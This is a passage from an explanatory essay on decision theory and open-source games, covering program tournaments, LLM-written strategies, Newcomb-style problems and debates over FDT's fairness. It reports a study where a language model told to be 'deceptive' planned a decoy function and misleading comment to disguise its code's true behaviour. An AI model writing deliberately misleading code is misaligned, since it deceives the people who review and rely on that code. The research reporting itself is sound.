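The two programs that did best in the reruns were nearly DefectBots, and they did well because so many others were easy to exploit. Another commenter checked the programs that had cooperated with selbram's and found that all but two would always have cooperated with a DefectBot. One program chose its move partly by searching the other's code for words such as "eval". Another entrant noticed before submitting that their program cooperated with DefectBot and defected against itself, but submitted it unchanged.

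Selbram had intended to write a conditional cooperator, which would check that its opponent properly examined the code it received and, if so, copy what the opponent would do. Selbram expected many other copying programs and much mutual cooperation, but few entries passed the check.

Quinn's program waited nine seconds before defecting. Any opponent that ran it twice to see what it would do ran out of time and scored 0 instead of the 1 it would have got from mutual defection. This lowered a rival's score without raising Quinn's, which helps in a contest for first place but gains nothing for an agent that cares only about its own payoff.

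The rules also made cooperation harder than it would be among the copies and near-copies discussed earlier, because programs did not play against themselves and nobody could submit more than one. Commenters expected a rerun with new entries to go differently, because a program can easily detect opponents that choose at random and defect against them. The tournament is therefore good evidence that amateur programmers found it hard to make use of an opponent's code, but weak evidence about which programs would do well once entrants had learned from the first round.

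*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a second tournament, in 2014, whose organisers made it easier for programs to read their opponents. They gave the programming language a built-in way to simulate the opponent safely, so entrants no longer had to prevent endless loops themselves. They also had the programs play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, so a program could respond to the opponent's past moves as well as its code.

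### Programs written by language models

Language models can now do the reading that most entrants failed at in 2013. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, began by asking models whether each of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time, and 84.2% when meaningless strings replaced the names in the code. Models did worse on programs that made random choices. The 239 programs respond only to past moves, so they are easier to predict than a program that is itself trying to predict its reader.

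In the main experiment, the model Kimi-K2 wrote the programs for both players. Each run had ten stages. At each stage, the model wrote each player's program after seeing the opponent's previous program and the results so far. The two programs then received each other's current code and played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave the model one of three goals. "Selfish" authors were told only to maximise their score, "cooperative" authors to maximise it as cooperatively as possible while defending themselves, and "deceptive" authors to mislead the opponent where that would help. Every pairing was run ten times. All three kinds generally scored best against cooperative authors. The selfish and deceptive authors moderately exploited the cooperative ones, but the deceptive authors did not do substantially better than their opponents.

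The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. The model still responded to its opponent between stages, when it rewrote its program. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, classed only 9.9% of the later programs as unrelated to the opponent's previous one. In the prisoner's dilemma, the code grew simpler over time as the model settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Tit-for-tat works without reading any code, so cooperation in this experiment may be due more to repeated play than to transparency.

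The same authors also wrote more complex code for the Coin Game, in which two players collect red and blue coins on a small grid. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin and loses 2 when the opponent takes one of her colour. One deceptive author planned a program that would simulate the opponent's next move, with a decoy function and a misleading comment to make it look like a "slightly improved greedy heuristic". The finished program still simulated the opponent but contained neither the decoy nor the comment. Even so, the plan shows that a hurried reader may misread published code.

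Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the average payoffs to calculate which kinds of author would spread in a population. Selfish authors took over in the Coin Game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative authors and a population of deceptive authors were both stable.

In a separate experiment, two copies of another model, DeepSeek-V3, independently wrote programs that were supposed to cooperate with similar programs. Over ten runs of a 20-round prisoner's dilemma, the programs cooperated in 342 of their 400 moves (85.5%). After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases.

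This gives some support to the idea that similar programs can cooperate without being identical. But the instructions had suggested cooperating at first and using tit-for-tat if the analysis of the code was inconclusive. Two programs that followed this advice would cooperate almost all the time, even if their measures of similarity were worthless.

### Strategies written in plain English

Glass uses the Open-Strategy Dictator Game, in which each player submits a short document in ordinary language instead of code. One player, the dictator, receives 60 units and either shares them equally with the other player, who has no say, or takes them all. A language model reads both documents and determines which option the dictator's strategy requires.

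A player who receives v units values them at ln(1 + v), so each extra unit adds less value than the one before. Sharing lowers the dictator's value from 4.11 to 3.43, a loss of 0.68, and raises the recipient's from 0 to 3.43, a gain about five times as large.

Each of nine strategies played every other strategy and a copy of itself, in both roles. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 made the 81 decisions and chose to share in 55 of them.

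| Strategy | When it shares | Shares given | Shares received | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | If the recipient would share with it | 8 | 8 | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | With cooperators that are not "overly generous" | 3 | 7 | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | If the recipient would share with an unconditional cooperator | 5 | 7 | 57.7 |
| Conditional cooperator | With strategies that show reciprocal cooperation | 7 | 7 | 56.3 |
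| Anti-exploiter | With strategies that seem kind or cooperative | 8 | 7 | 55.6 |
| Universalizability | If copies of the recipient would share with each other | 8 | 7 | 55.6 |
| Intelligence | If the recipient's choices depend on whom it meets in a complex way | 7 | 6 | 52.9 |
| Generous | Always | 9 | 5 | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Never | 0 | 1 | 40.4 |

Of the 36 pairings between different strategies, 19 ended with both sharing and eight with both taking. In the other nine, one side shared and the other took. Generous was the side that shared in four of these, and Cooperation coalition was the side that took in four. Selfish came last because only Generous ever shared with it.

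Two strategies that both favour cooperators can still take from each other. Cooperation coalition takes from Generous because unconditional giving rewards exploiters. Chivalry takes from anyone who would take from Generous, including Cooperation coalition, which takes from Chivalry in return.

This conflict also affects which strategies survive. Glass started from 2,000 random populations and let successful strategies spread under strong selection. In about 80% of them, Mirror, Cooperation coalition and Conditional cooperator each ended with a third of the population. In the rest, Chivalry and Generous both survived.

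Mirror's success depends partly on how the adjudicating model resolves a circular question. If each of two Mirrors shares only if the other would, both sharing and both taking are consistent outcomes. Löb's theorem determines the outcome for two FairBots, but nothing in the Mirror document determines it for two Mirrors. Claude Opus 4.6 chose sharing on the grounds that reciprocal strategies are cooperative in nature. Glass acknowledges that this outcome comes from the adjudicator and not from the strategy.

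Glass repeated the decisions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which matched the original decisions in 79 and 78 of 81 cases, respectively. The results are therefore unlikely to come from one model's idiosyncratic reading, but they could still reflect a habit that the models share, such as a preference for cooperative interpretations.

The choice of strategies and payoffs matters more. Seven of the nine strategies are conditional, which leaves Selfish with little to exploit. The result also depends on the dictator valuing half the endowment at more than half as much as the whole. When Glass lowered that value to less than half, Selfish took over. At exactly half, which is the value for a player who values every unit equally, Selfish tied with three conditional strategies.

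### Choosing a strategy and choosing an act

The adjudicating model in this game carries out a document that its author submitted earlier, so nobody chooses while in the dictator's position. As in any program game, a CDT author therefore has a causal reason to submit a conditional cooperator such as Mirror. This undercuts Glass's argument that the game rewards functional over causal decision theory because a dictator who reasons causally about each decision always takes.

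Glass's own two calculations support this. In the first, each author chooses the best strategy given what the others will submit. In the second, authors who care about everyone's welfare choose together because they all reason alike, as FDT suggests. Both favour conditional cooperation, and Glass concludes that the case for conditional altruism does not depend on which decision theory the authors use.

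The tournament entrants and the models that wrote programs were also choosing what to submit, so their results do not distinguish between the three theories either.

Only Topper's agents choose by a stated theory after being read, and that simulation would have been more informative if it had included EDT. In the prisoner's dilemma, an EDT agent that expected other EDT agents to choose as it did would earn as much as Topper's FDT agents. In the transparent Newcomb problem, EDT agents would take both boxes and become rarer, as the CDT agents do. The prisoner's dilemma would separate EDT from FDT only if the signal were correlated with the agents' choices for some reason other than shared reasoning.

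The experiments are more useful as evidence about readable programs. Near-unconditional defectors did best in the 2013 reruns, when few entrants could read code well, while Selfish came last in 2026, when a language model read every document. Better reading probably explains part of the change, but cooperation in the later game also gave the other party more relative to what the cooperator gave up. In 2013 a program gave up 1 point to give its opponent 2, whereas Glass's dictators gave recipients about five times what they themselves gave up.

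## Does choosing policies in advance buy cooperation at the price of exploitation?

Topper's FDT agents knew the exact mix of opponents in their population, whereas a real agent would have to estimate it. An agent that keeps to a policy it chose in advance gets home from the desert, but keeping to that policy ruins it if a blackmailer threatens it by mistake. How bad this loss looks depends on what it is compared with.

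### Three measures of loss

One can compare an agent's result with what the best available policy would have earned against the same opponent. Because the opponent may read the agent, the comparison must let the opponent respond to that policy too. (If the comparison held the opponent's actions fixed, every traveller who paid for his ride would count as having lost $1,000, which assumes the CDT agent's view of the case.) By this measure, FairBot loses 1 against CooperateBot, because it earns 2 where a defector would have earned 3.

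A milder test is whether the agent gets less than it could have guaranteed itself. A player in the prisoner's dilemma can guarantee 1 by defecting. FairBot never gets less than that, but an FDT agent that cooperates on partial evidence gets 0 if its opponent defects.

The remaining comparison is with an agent that follows another theory in the same position. An FDT agent that takes $1 from a natural $9 rock loses nothing by this measure, because a CDT agent would also get $1.

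The earlier blackmail figures measured losses against never having met the blackmailer. The victim can't choose that, but it can guarantee losing no more than $1,000 by paying. An FDT agent that refuses a mistaken threat therefore ends up $999,000 below what it could have guaranteed itself, even when its policy costs less on average than paying.

### What a driver can charge

A driver who knows that a traveller will pay can raise her price. Solving the earlier accuracy condition for the price shows that refusing becomes the better policy once she charges more than

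V(2a − 1)/a

where V is the value of his life and a is her accuracy. At the usual stakes, a driver who is right 60% of the time can charge up to $333,333. One who is right 99% of the time can charge $989,899, which brings her $980,000 on average and leaves him $10,000, the same as a refuser gets from her occasional mistakes.

The traveller could not have guaranteed himself a better outcome, since any driver can leave him to die. He also did no worse than a CDT traveller would have. Whether a better policy was available depends on how the driver set her price.

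Suppose she works out the most he would pay and charges that. A traveller whose policy is to pay up to $1,000 then averages $989,010, if the trip is still worth making for her. The traveller without a limit averages $979,010 less, and by the first measure she has exploited him.

A limit is dangerous, however, if the price is fixed. A taxi firm that charges everyone $5,000 will leave behind a traveller who will pay only $1,000, except when it misjudges him, so he averages $10,000. With a limit of $5,000, he would average $985,050 with either the firm or the driver who charges as much as the traveller will pay. Raising the limit from $1,000 to $5,000 costs him $3,960 with that driver and gains him $975,050 with the firm, so it is worth doing if more than about one driver in 250 charges the fixed fare.

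A traveller who knows roughly what rides cost can therefore adopt a policy of paying that also protects him against overcharging, and he loses little by doing so. A CDT traveller can't use any of these limits, because he will pay nothing once he is in town.

### A wrong estimate of who reads

Some drivers may not read travellers at all. Suppose a share g of drivers read perfectly and rescue only those who will pay. The rest rescue anyone they find and ask for $1,000 afterwards. A traveller who can't tell them apart gets V − c if his policy is to pay and (1 − g)V on average if it is to refuse. Paying is better when

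g > c/V

At the usual stakes, this means the traveller should pay if more than 0.1% of drivers read him. If he thinks there is a 10% chance that one driver in 50 reads him, and a 90% chance that none does, he expects 0.2% of drivers to read him, so he should pay.

Wrongly refusing to pay can cost him far more than wrongly paying. If he pays because he thinks readers are common, but there are none, he loses $1,000. If he refuses because he thinks there are none, he loses $49,000 on average when 5% of drivers are readers, and $999,000 when all of them are.

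When the driver would have rescued anyone, a CDT traveller ends up $1,000 better off than one who pays. By the first and third measures this is a loss for the payer, but it is small compared with what the policy of paying gains from drivers who can read the traveller.

### Rocks among the readers

In the $10 game, suppose a share h of the agent's opponents are $9 rocks. The rest are readers, who name whatever number earns them most against the agent's policy. An agent that always names $5 gets nothing from the rocks and $5 from the readers, so it averages 5(1 − h). An agent that yields to a demand of $9 gets $1 from everyone, because every reader demands $9. A CDT agent earns the same. Insisting on $5 is therefore better when fewer than 80% of opponents are rocks, the same threshold as for the agent that could not read its human opponent. Compared with the other policy, insisting loses $1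 a game if every opponent is a rock, and yielding loses $4 a game if every opponent is a reader. Neither agent earns less than it could guarantee itself, because that amount is $0: an opponent can always name $10 and leave it with nothing.

The agent can do better than insisting every time if it follows Yudkowsky's rule for unfair offers and yields to a $9 demand slightly less than five times in nine. It still gets $5 from readers, and it also gets something from rocks. Always yielding is then better only if more than about 90% of the parties it meets are rocks, up from 80% if it always insists.

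If the agent can tell rocks from readers, it can yield to the rocks and insist on $5 with the readers. This earns an average of h + 5(1 − h) = 5 − 4h dollars, more than either simple policy earns in any mixed population. With one rock in five, the average is $4.20.

The agent only needs to recognise readers often enough that they gain nothing by posing as rocks. A reader who demands $9 and passes for a rock with probability m averages 9m dollars, which is more than the $5 she would get without posing when m is above 56%. An agent that would be fooled 55% of the time still averages $4.20, because no reader poses. If it would be fooled 60% of the time, every reader poses and its average falls to $0.68, less than it would earn by always yielding. Refusing one apparent rock in ten makes posing unprofitable again and raises the agent's average to $4.18.

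Macé, Clifton and Kollin analyse a game of Chicken with the same structure and higher stakes in *Open-minded updatelessness*. Alice faces a predictor who moves first but foresees her policy. She gets 0 if he swerves and she dares, −1 if he dares and she swerves, and −10 if they crash. A normal predictor swerves if he foresees that she will dare whatever he does. A "crazy" predictor always dares. If Alice always dares, her expected payoff is −10 times the probability that he is crazy. If she swerves when he dares, she gets −1. She should therefore always dare only if she thinks the probability that he is crazy is below one in ten.

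One formula covers all these cases. Let G be what a policy gains when the other side reads it and responds, and L what it loses when the other side is unresponsive. The policy is worth having when (1 − h)G > hL, or

h < G/(G + L)

| Problem | Policy | Gain with a reader | Loss with an unresponsive opponent | Best if the unresponsive share is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiker | Pay in town | $999,000 | $1,000 | 99.9% |
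| $10 game | Insist on $5 | $4 | $1 | 80% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, moving second | Answer cooperation with cooperation | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Chicken | Always dare | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Blackmail | Refuse | $1,000 | $999,000 | 0.1% |

The hitchhiker can be badly wrong about drivers and still be right to pay. The blackmail victim has almost no room for error.

### When both sides want to move first

The researcher Abram Demski argues that updateless agents have an advantage over updateful ones. An opponent who reads an agent's policy and responds as best he can will give in to a bully, and won't try to bully an agent that never gives in. An updateless agent can be either kind of agent because it in effect chooses its policy before the opponent responds, but two updateless agents can't both choose first.

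Suppose two of them play the $10 game. Before learning anything about the other, each thinks there is a 60% chance that it yields and a 40% chance that it insists on $5. Naming $9 is then worth $5.40 and naming $5 is worth $5, so both name $9 and get nothing. Each would have got $1 by yielding, but neither has exploited the other, because neither gained. They have failed to coordinate. (Exact copies that know they are copies still name $5 each.)

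Demski traces the difficulty to the prior, the agent's beliefs before it observes anything. An updateless agent coordinates its responses to different observations by evaluating them all with a single prior. Two separate agents don't share a prior in this way. Game theorists usually explain how players come to expect the same outcome by supposing that the players play many times, or imagine doing so, and adjust to each other. This requires learning about each other, but the updateless agent wants to settle its policy before it learns. Repeated play also makes many outcomes stable, including some that are bad for everyone, so learning would not guarantee a good result.

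He therefore thinks updateless decision theory offers no general method for cooperation between several agents. FairBots do cooperate, but he regards their use of Löb's theorem as a toy model of the agreement that updateless agents would need. He also points out that FairBot's step-by-step reasoning resembles a strategy of cooperating until the other side defects and then never cooperating again, which would make even FairBot a simple kind of learner.

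### Does an updateless agent refuse to learn?

Martín Soto sees a more general trade-off. Letting an act depend on a piece of information helps the agent respond well to it, but also gives whoever controls the information some control over the act. In Chicken, for example, a driver who dares only if the other swerves will never crash, but anyone who reads him knows they can beat him by daring.

Thinking can have the same effect as observing. In a game of Chicken, an agent that works out that its opponent is sure to dare will want to swerve. An agent that fears this may fix its policy early, when its beliefs are crudest, and this can lead to a race to commit first. Soto argues that learning everything and deciding afterwards what to use doesn't solve the problem. If the later decision depends on the information, readers can take advantage of it, and if it doesn't, the agent has still decided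 in advance.

Yudkowsky argues that an updateless agent has no need to avoid information. It reacts to each observation as its earlier self would have wanted, so learning something new can't upset its policy. The only exception would be an opponent that harmed its own interests to punish the agent simply for learning.

Soto agrees that an updateless agent can learn whatever it likes, but says his argument is about which acts should depend on which information. The agent's prior determines the answer, so agents with different priors will reach different answers and may crash even if they understand each other perfectly.

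Yudkowsky's point refutes the claim that updateless agents must avoid knowledge. In the transparent Newcomb problem, the EDT agent would pay for a blindfold, but an updateless agent has no use for one. It can also learn from experience in the ordinary sense. In the $10 game, its policy might be to insist on $5 until reliable records show that more than 80% of opponents are natural rocks, and then to yield.

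Soto's trade-off reappears if opponents can influence the records. Readers who know the policy could pose as rocks until the recorded share passes 80%, then collect $9 from every game. The agent would need to discount the records according to how easily someone could have faked them, and that judgement again comes from its prior.

One proposed way around the trade-off is for an agent to update on the results of its own reasoning but stay updateless about observations, so that it never has a reason to stop thinking. Such an agent would lose some bets whose outcome depends on a mathematical fact, such as a distant digit of pi. Soto doubts that anyone can draw a sharp line between reasoning and observation, and adds that other agents might still gain by fixing their policies before they think.

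Another proposal is to answer a committed bully by daring just often enough that he regrets committing. Soto replies that the bully might have a different idea of what is fair and commit to punishing this response too. An agent could also base its choice on random numbers that nobody can predict. This protects it from readers who want to take advantage of it, but does not help in the desert, where the traveller wants the driver to predict that he will pay.

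Soto argues against the hope that very capable AI systems will avoid conflict simply by being updateless. He grants that intelligence usually makes problems easier, but compares this one to beating a copy of oneself at Go, which gets no easier as both players improve. More intelligent bargainers may find better ways to reach agreement, but also better ways to get a larger share.

### A prior that includes too much

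*A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (Demski, 2024) describes a bet that tests how long an agent should keep to its policy. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin once. If it lands heads, she will pay the agent $10,000 every week, provided that the agent would have paid her on tails. The coin has landed tails, so she asks the agent for $100 every week.

Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth $4,950 a week. An updateless agent therefore pays, and keeps paying for as long as she asks, because each request concerns the same coin and the calculation doesn't change. A CDT or EDT agent in the same position keeps its $100. Demski suspects that many people who would pay in the first week would feel foolish by the hundredth.

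He then raises a deeper problem. An agent needs a broad prior to learn what kind of world it lives in, and a broad prior includes some very strange worlds. Suppose an agent starts by giving equal probability to living on Earth and living in a world ruled by lizards, who reward anyone whose policy is to behave updatefully everywhere else. If that reward is worth more than $4,950, the agent's best policy is to refuse a single round of the coin bet on Earth, and it will refuse even after a lifetime of evidence that it lives on Earth.

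Even if the lizards' world has a prior probability of only one in a million, a reward worth about $5 billion is enough, unless there is a limit to how much any reward can be worth to the agent. The same calculation could lead a traveller to refuse the driver and die in the desert because of imaginary lizards.

A commenter objects that any agent with strange beliefs has this problem. For example, an ordinary updateful agent might never eat apples because it expects a god to reward it for abstaining after it dies. Demski replies that evidence can change the updateful agent's mind, whereas an updateless agent gives the lizards their original weight forever.

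One remedy is for the agent to wait before updating on each piece of evidence. It would then pay in the coin bet for a while before stopping, and it would stop caring about the lizards once it had been on Earth long enough. Demski offers this to illustrate what learning might require, without insisting that rational agents must do it. The delay would matter to parties that can read the agent. If a driver could be paid only after the agent had updated on being rescued, the driver would foresee the agent's refusal and leave it behind.

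He also sketches a bargain between the two ways the coin could have landed. Suppose the agent has $500 and will receive the request five times. A standard bargaining rule maximises the product of what the two sides end up with. If the agent pays twice, it has $300 on tails and would have had $20,500 on heads, for a product of 6.15 million. Paying once gives 4.2 million and paying three times gives 6.1 million, so under this rule the agent pays twice. An updateless agent that maximises expected money would pay all five times.

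This result depends on assuming that both sides get nothing if they fail to agree. If each side kept its $500 instead, the tails side could only lose from a deal and would never pay. Demski acknowledges that the heads side has nothing to offer in return and imagines the payments as part of some larger bargain. The sketch shows how an agent could limit what it pays to benefit a world that never came about, but it doesn't yet justify any particular limit.

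### A prior that leaves something out

Macé and colleagues consider the opposite problem, in which the agent's prior omits a possibility. Suppose it has never occurred to Alice that a predictor might be crazy. She plans to dare whatever happens, expecting every predictor to foresee this and swerve. Then she sees a predictor dare and realises that some may dare regardless.

If she is *closed-minded*, she ignores the discovery and crashes. If she is *open-minded*, she works out what her prior should have been if she had thought of crazy predictors, and follows the best policy under that prior. Suppose she decides that she should have given crazy predictors a probability of one half. Under that prior, daring is worth −5 and swerving when he dares is worth −1, so she swerves.

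An open-minded agent is still updateless. If Alice decides that the right prior was 5%, daring had an expected value of −0.5, so she dares, even though she is about to crash. A normal predictor would have foreseen her choice and swerved, so the one in front of her must be crazy. An updateful agent that saw the predictor dare would swerve, whatever its prior had been.

An open-minded agent, which revises its prior when it thinks of new possibilities, can be exploited by those who can read it. Suppose a dare would make Alice think of crazy predictors and give them a prior of one half. A normal predictor can foresee this and dare, and she then swerves and gets −1, whereas a closed-minded agent would have got 0 against him. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both follow the best policy under its revised prior and be safe from this kind of manipulation. An agent could ignore new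 possibilities whenever considering them would leave it open to exploitation, but under a prior of one half it then averages −5 instead of −1, and Macé and colleagues prefer the exploitable agent.

The sizes of the two possible losses support them in this game. If Alice revises her prior to one half when only 5% of predictors are crazy, she averages −1 instead of −0.5. If she stays closed-minded when half of them are crazy, she averages −5 instead of −1. By the first measure, being manipulated does leave her worse off, but only by what she gives up by swerving.

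Demski argues for open-mindedness by imagining designers who know what people value but can't tell which of two priors represents human beliefs. If acting on the wrong prior could be catastrophic, they would want an AI system to find out which is right and use it, rather than stay updateless between the two. He thinks people are in a similar position with their own priors, since they are still working out which beliefs they should have started with.

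### When a conditional policy is enough

A policy can safely depend on a fact about the opponent if nobody gains by faking that fact. In the desert, the traveller could pay the drivers who read him and refuse to pay those who would have rescued anyone. A reader who wants her $1,000 has no reason to pretend that she would rescue anyone. But the traveller can still misidentify drivers by mistake. If half of all drivers can read him, this policy beats paying everyone only if he misidentifies fewer than about one reader in a thousand, so paying everyone is more sensible.

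In the $10 game, a reader who passes for a rock can gain $4. In Chicken, a normal predictor gains by passing for a crazy one, and a blackmailer gains if her victim believes she would have threatened anyone. The trade-off is real in these cases. The agent must recognise impostors often enough to make posing unprofitable, refuse some apparently unresponsive opponents at random, or accept that it will sometimes lose to one side or the other.

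An agent that expects these losses might want to change how it decides. In 2024, Demski knew of no proof that an updateless agent would leave its own decision procedure alone. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives one for an agent that chooses a whole policy at once, assuming that payoffs depend only on the agent's outward behaviour. For any policy in which the agent modifies itself, another policy produces the same behaviour without the modification. The two have equal payoffs, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. It therefore gains nothing from the binding commitment that would have been worth $979,010 to a CDT traveller.

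Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because a single calculation fixes every act, so the agent never has to trust a later decision. For UDT 1.0, which chooses one response at a time, they must also assume that its separate choices never fail to coordinate, as they could when two copies had to return different letters.

The assumption about outward behaviour also fails with some readers. An LDT agent that yields only to natural rocks responds to how its opponent came to demand $9, as well as to the demand itself. Macé and colleagues note that an open-minded agent might prefer to become closed-minded if others could simulate a fixed policy more easily. Conditional policies can also be harder to simulate. Each exception that protects an agent from impostors makes its code longer, and a DupocBot defects if it can't prove within its limit that the agent will cooperate.

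## Does doing better when read show that a theory is right?

When another party can read the agent accurately, an FDT agent usually ends up at least as well off as a CDT or EDT agent. FDT's defenders take this as evidence that the theory is correct. Such arguments are called "Why Ain'cha Rich?" arguments, after a 1981 paper by the philosopher David Lewis. The title is the question one-boxers ask two-boxers who claim to be more rational.

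Yudkowsky and Soares argue that anyone would be delighted to hear that their daughter follows FDT, because FDT agents get more of what they want. They say that if another theory were correct, her parents would have to hide decision theory textbooks from her in case she accepted that theory and did worse.

This example measures a theory by how glad we would be to learn that someone follows it. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, replies that which theory we would hope someone follows depends on the facts. If his child might carry a gene that causes cancer, he would hope that she followed EDT, but if he knew that she did not carry it, he would hope that she followed CDT. A causal theorist can add that good news about a person does not by itself give that person a reason to act.

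### Rich for the wrong reason

*Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) quotes a version of Newcomb's problem by the causal decision theorist James Joyce. On Monday a psychologist stops you on your way to the bank and offers you $1,000. The previous Friday, he had put $1,000,000 into your account if he expected you to refuse the offer, and nothing if he expected you to accept. Refusing now can't change whether he deposited the money. Everyone who accepts ends up $1,000 richer than if she had refused. Most people who refuse end up richer than most who accept, but they already had the $1,000,000 when he stopped them.

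Causal theorists therefore say that such problems reward irrational dispositions. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Lewis made this argument, as did Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who helped to develop CDT. Greene reads these theorists as claiming, more narrowly, that the predictor rewards a choice that happens to be irrational. The predictor does not reward irrationality itself, since she pays anyone she expects to one-box. Greene thinks that causal theorists should accept that rational agents sometimes end up poorer.

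Someone can accept this and still recommend becoming a one-boxer if they share Parfit's view that it can be rational to make oneself disposed to act irrationally. In an example Parfit took from the economist Thomas Schelling, a robber threatens a man's children to make him open his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but what he does under its influence is irrational, even if it is useful. Similarly, the stranded traveller has good reason to become someone who pays, even if the payment itself is irrational.

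MacAskill defends a similar position, global CDT, which applies CDT's test to acts, characters, rules and anything else one can evaluate. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting may be the right act even though it is better to be the sort of person who cooperates, for instance because other people can tell what sort of person one is. He sees no paradox in this, because the two verdicts are about different things.

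Yudkowsky and Soares reply that saying "this problem rewards irrationality" can explain why a theory already known to be bad sometimes does well, but can't show that a theory is bad. They imagine "alphabetical decision theory", which picks whichever option comes first in the alphabet. A predictor could reward people who follow this theory and punish everyone else, but nobody should adopt the theory, because it does badly in almost every other situation. That predictor also pays people for using a particular rule, whereas Newcomb's predictor pays anyone she expects to leave the $1,000, whatever their reason.

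### What makes a problem fair?

No theory can do best in every problem, since somebody could always punish its followers. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore limit their claim to fair problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the agent does or would do in that problem. They know of no intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory.

They also describe a game that causes trouble for this definition. Pressing either of two buttons pays $100 unless a copy of the FDT agent presses the same one. An FDT agent that does not randomise always matches its copy and gets nothing. A CDT agent that works out which button the copy will press can choose the other and collect $100. FDT does worse here even though the payoff seems to depend only on which button the player presses.

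Yudkowsky and Soares consider this game unfair to the FDT agent. They would compare the FDT agent's result with a CDT agent's result in a game that punishes acting like a copy of the CDT agent. But they have no general method for converting a problem unfair to one theory into a matching problem unfair to another.

One might repair the definition by requiring that an act earn the same payoff whoever performs it. The button game would then be unfair, because a CDT agent can find a button that pays and an FDT agent can't. But a causal theorist would say that the payoffs are the same for both, because the copy's choice is a separate event and the FDT agent would have collected $100 if it had pressed the other button. So whether the game is fair depends on whether the copy's choice would have changed along with the agent's, and the theories disagree about that.

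Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, makes a more general version of this objection in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He asks what it means for the outcome to "depend" only on the agent's behaviour. Evidential theorists will read this as evidential dependence, and on that reading EDT often does better than FDT. Causal theorists will say that even Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box. Schwarz accepts that FDT agents may do better in many fair problems under some sense of "depends", but he thinks that sense is tailored to FDT.

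### Can a reader who inspects reasoning be fair?

Greene makes a similar distinction without relying on the word "depends". He calls a problem *theory-extensional* if the conditions for reward make no essential reference to the theory the agent uses. Newcomb's problem qualifies because the predictor's forecast of the act determines the reward. A problem in which a demon kills followers of CDT does not qualify. Counting those deaths against CDT would be like judging a flu treatment by a trial in which somebody poisoned every patient who received it.

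By this test, a reader can inspect an agent's reasoning as closely as she likes and still pose a fair problem, as long as she uses what she finds only to predict what the agent will do. The driver in the desert and the blackmailer both meet this condition.

Some of the programs that play the prisoner's dilemma respond to more than how the other program acts toward them. DupocBot defects against a program if it can't find a short enough proof that the program will cooperate, so it may cooperate with one program and defect against another that behaves identically but has more complicated code. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot because of how CooperateBot treats DefectBot. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it unfair to punish an agent in one problem for what it would do in another.

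Fair problems therefore leave out some sensible ways to use what one reads about an agent. A lender may want to know how a borrower treats other creditors, and a program may be designed to reject code it can't analyze. FDT could do best in every fair problem and still do badly with readers like these.

In his reply to MacAskill's critique, Demski agrees that Yudkowsky and Soares should have defined fairness rigorously. He suggests describing each problem as a game tree for one player, showing the possible moves and what the player knows when making them. Such a tree can't represent a reward for reasoning in a particular way, so it can't describe an unfair problem. An updateless agent follows the plan that has the highest expected value when judged from the start of the tree. CDT also requires the plan to be best from each later point, which rules out paying the driver. Demski acknowledges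 that this definition doesn't cover games with several players, so it doesn't settle what is fair between two agents that read each other.

### Burning to death to save $100

MacAskill's best-known objection is a case called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Taking Right costs $100. Left contains a bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn slowly to death. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left if and only if she predicted that the agent would take Right. She left a note saying that she predicted Right. Only one in a trillion trillion of her predictions is wrong. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor, so its choice can't affect its reputation.

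CDT and EDT agents take Right and pay $100. According to MacAskill, an FDT agent takes Left. It reasons that if its decision function returned "Left", the predictor's simulation would almost certainly have returned "Left" too, and the box would have been empty.

Let D be the cost of burning to death, in dollars, and ε the predictor's error rate. A policy of taking Left costs εD on average, and a policy of taking Right costs $100. Left is the better policy when

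D < $100/ε

If ε is 10⁻²⁴, an FDT agent takes Left unless it values avoiding this death at more than $10²⁶. The problem also arises with much less accurate predictors. If death is as bad as losing $1,000,000, as in the hitchhiker problem, any error rate below one in 10,000 is low enough.

MacAskill thinks any plausible decision theory must satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent that is certain of its situation and of each act's result should choose the act with the best result. FDT violates this principle because it requires the agent to take the box with the bomb, even though the agent can see the bomb and could live by paying $100.

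Some defenders reply that paying the driver at the cash machine violates the principle too. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the traveller should pay, but it does not persuade Schwarz, who thinks it is right to take both transparent boxes and to give in to blackmail.

Demski argues that one should judge a policy by the odds before the agent saw anything. He compares an agent facing the bomb to a gambler who took a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour and lost. Losing does not show that the bet was foolish. Another commenter makes the same point about people who board a plane that later crashes.

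In these comparisons, the gambler who learns that he has lost and the passenger who learns that the plane is going down have nothing left to decide, but the agent facing the bomb can still choose to save its life. To justify taking Left, Demski also needs the claim, which critics reject, that an agent should carry out a good policy even after learning that it has turned out badly.

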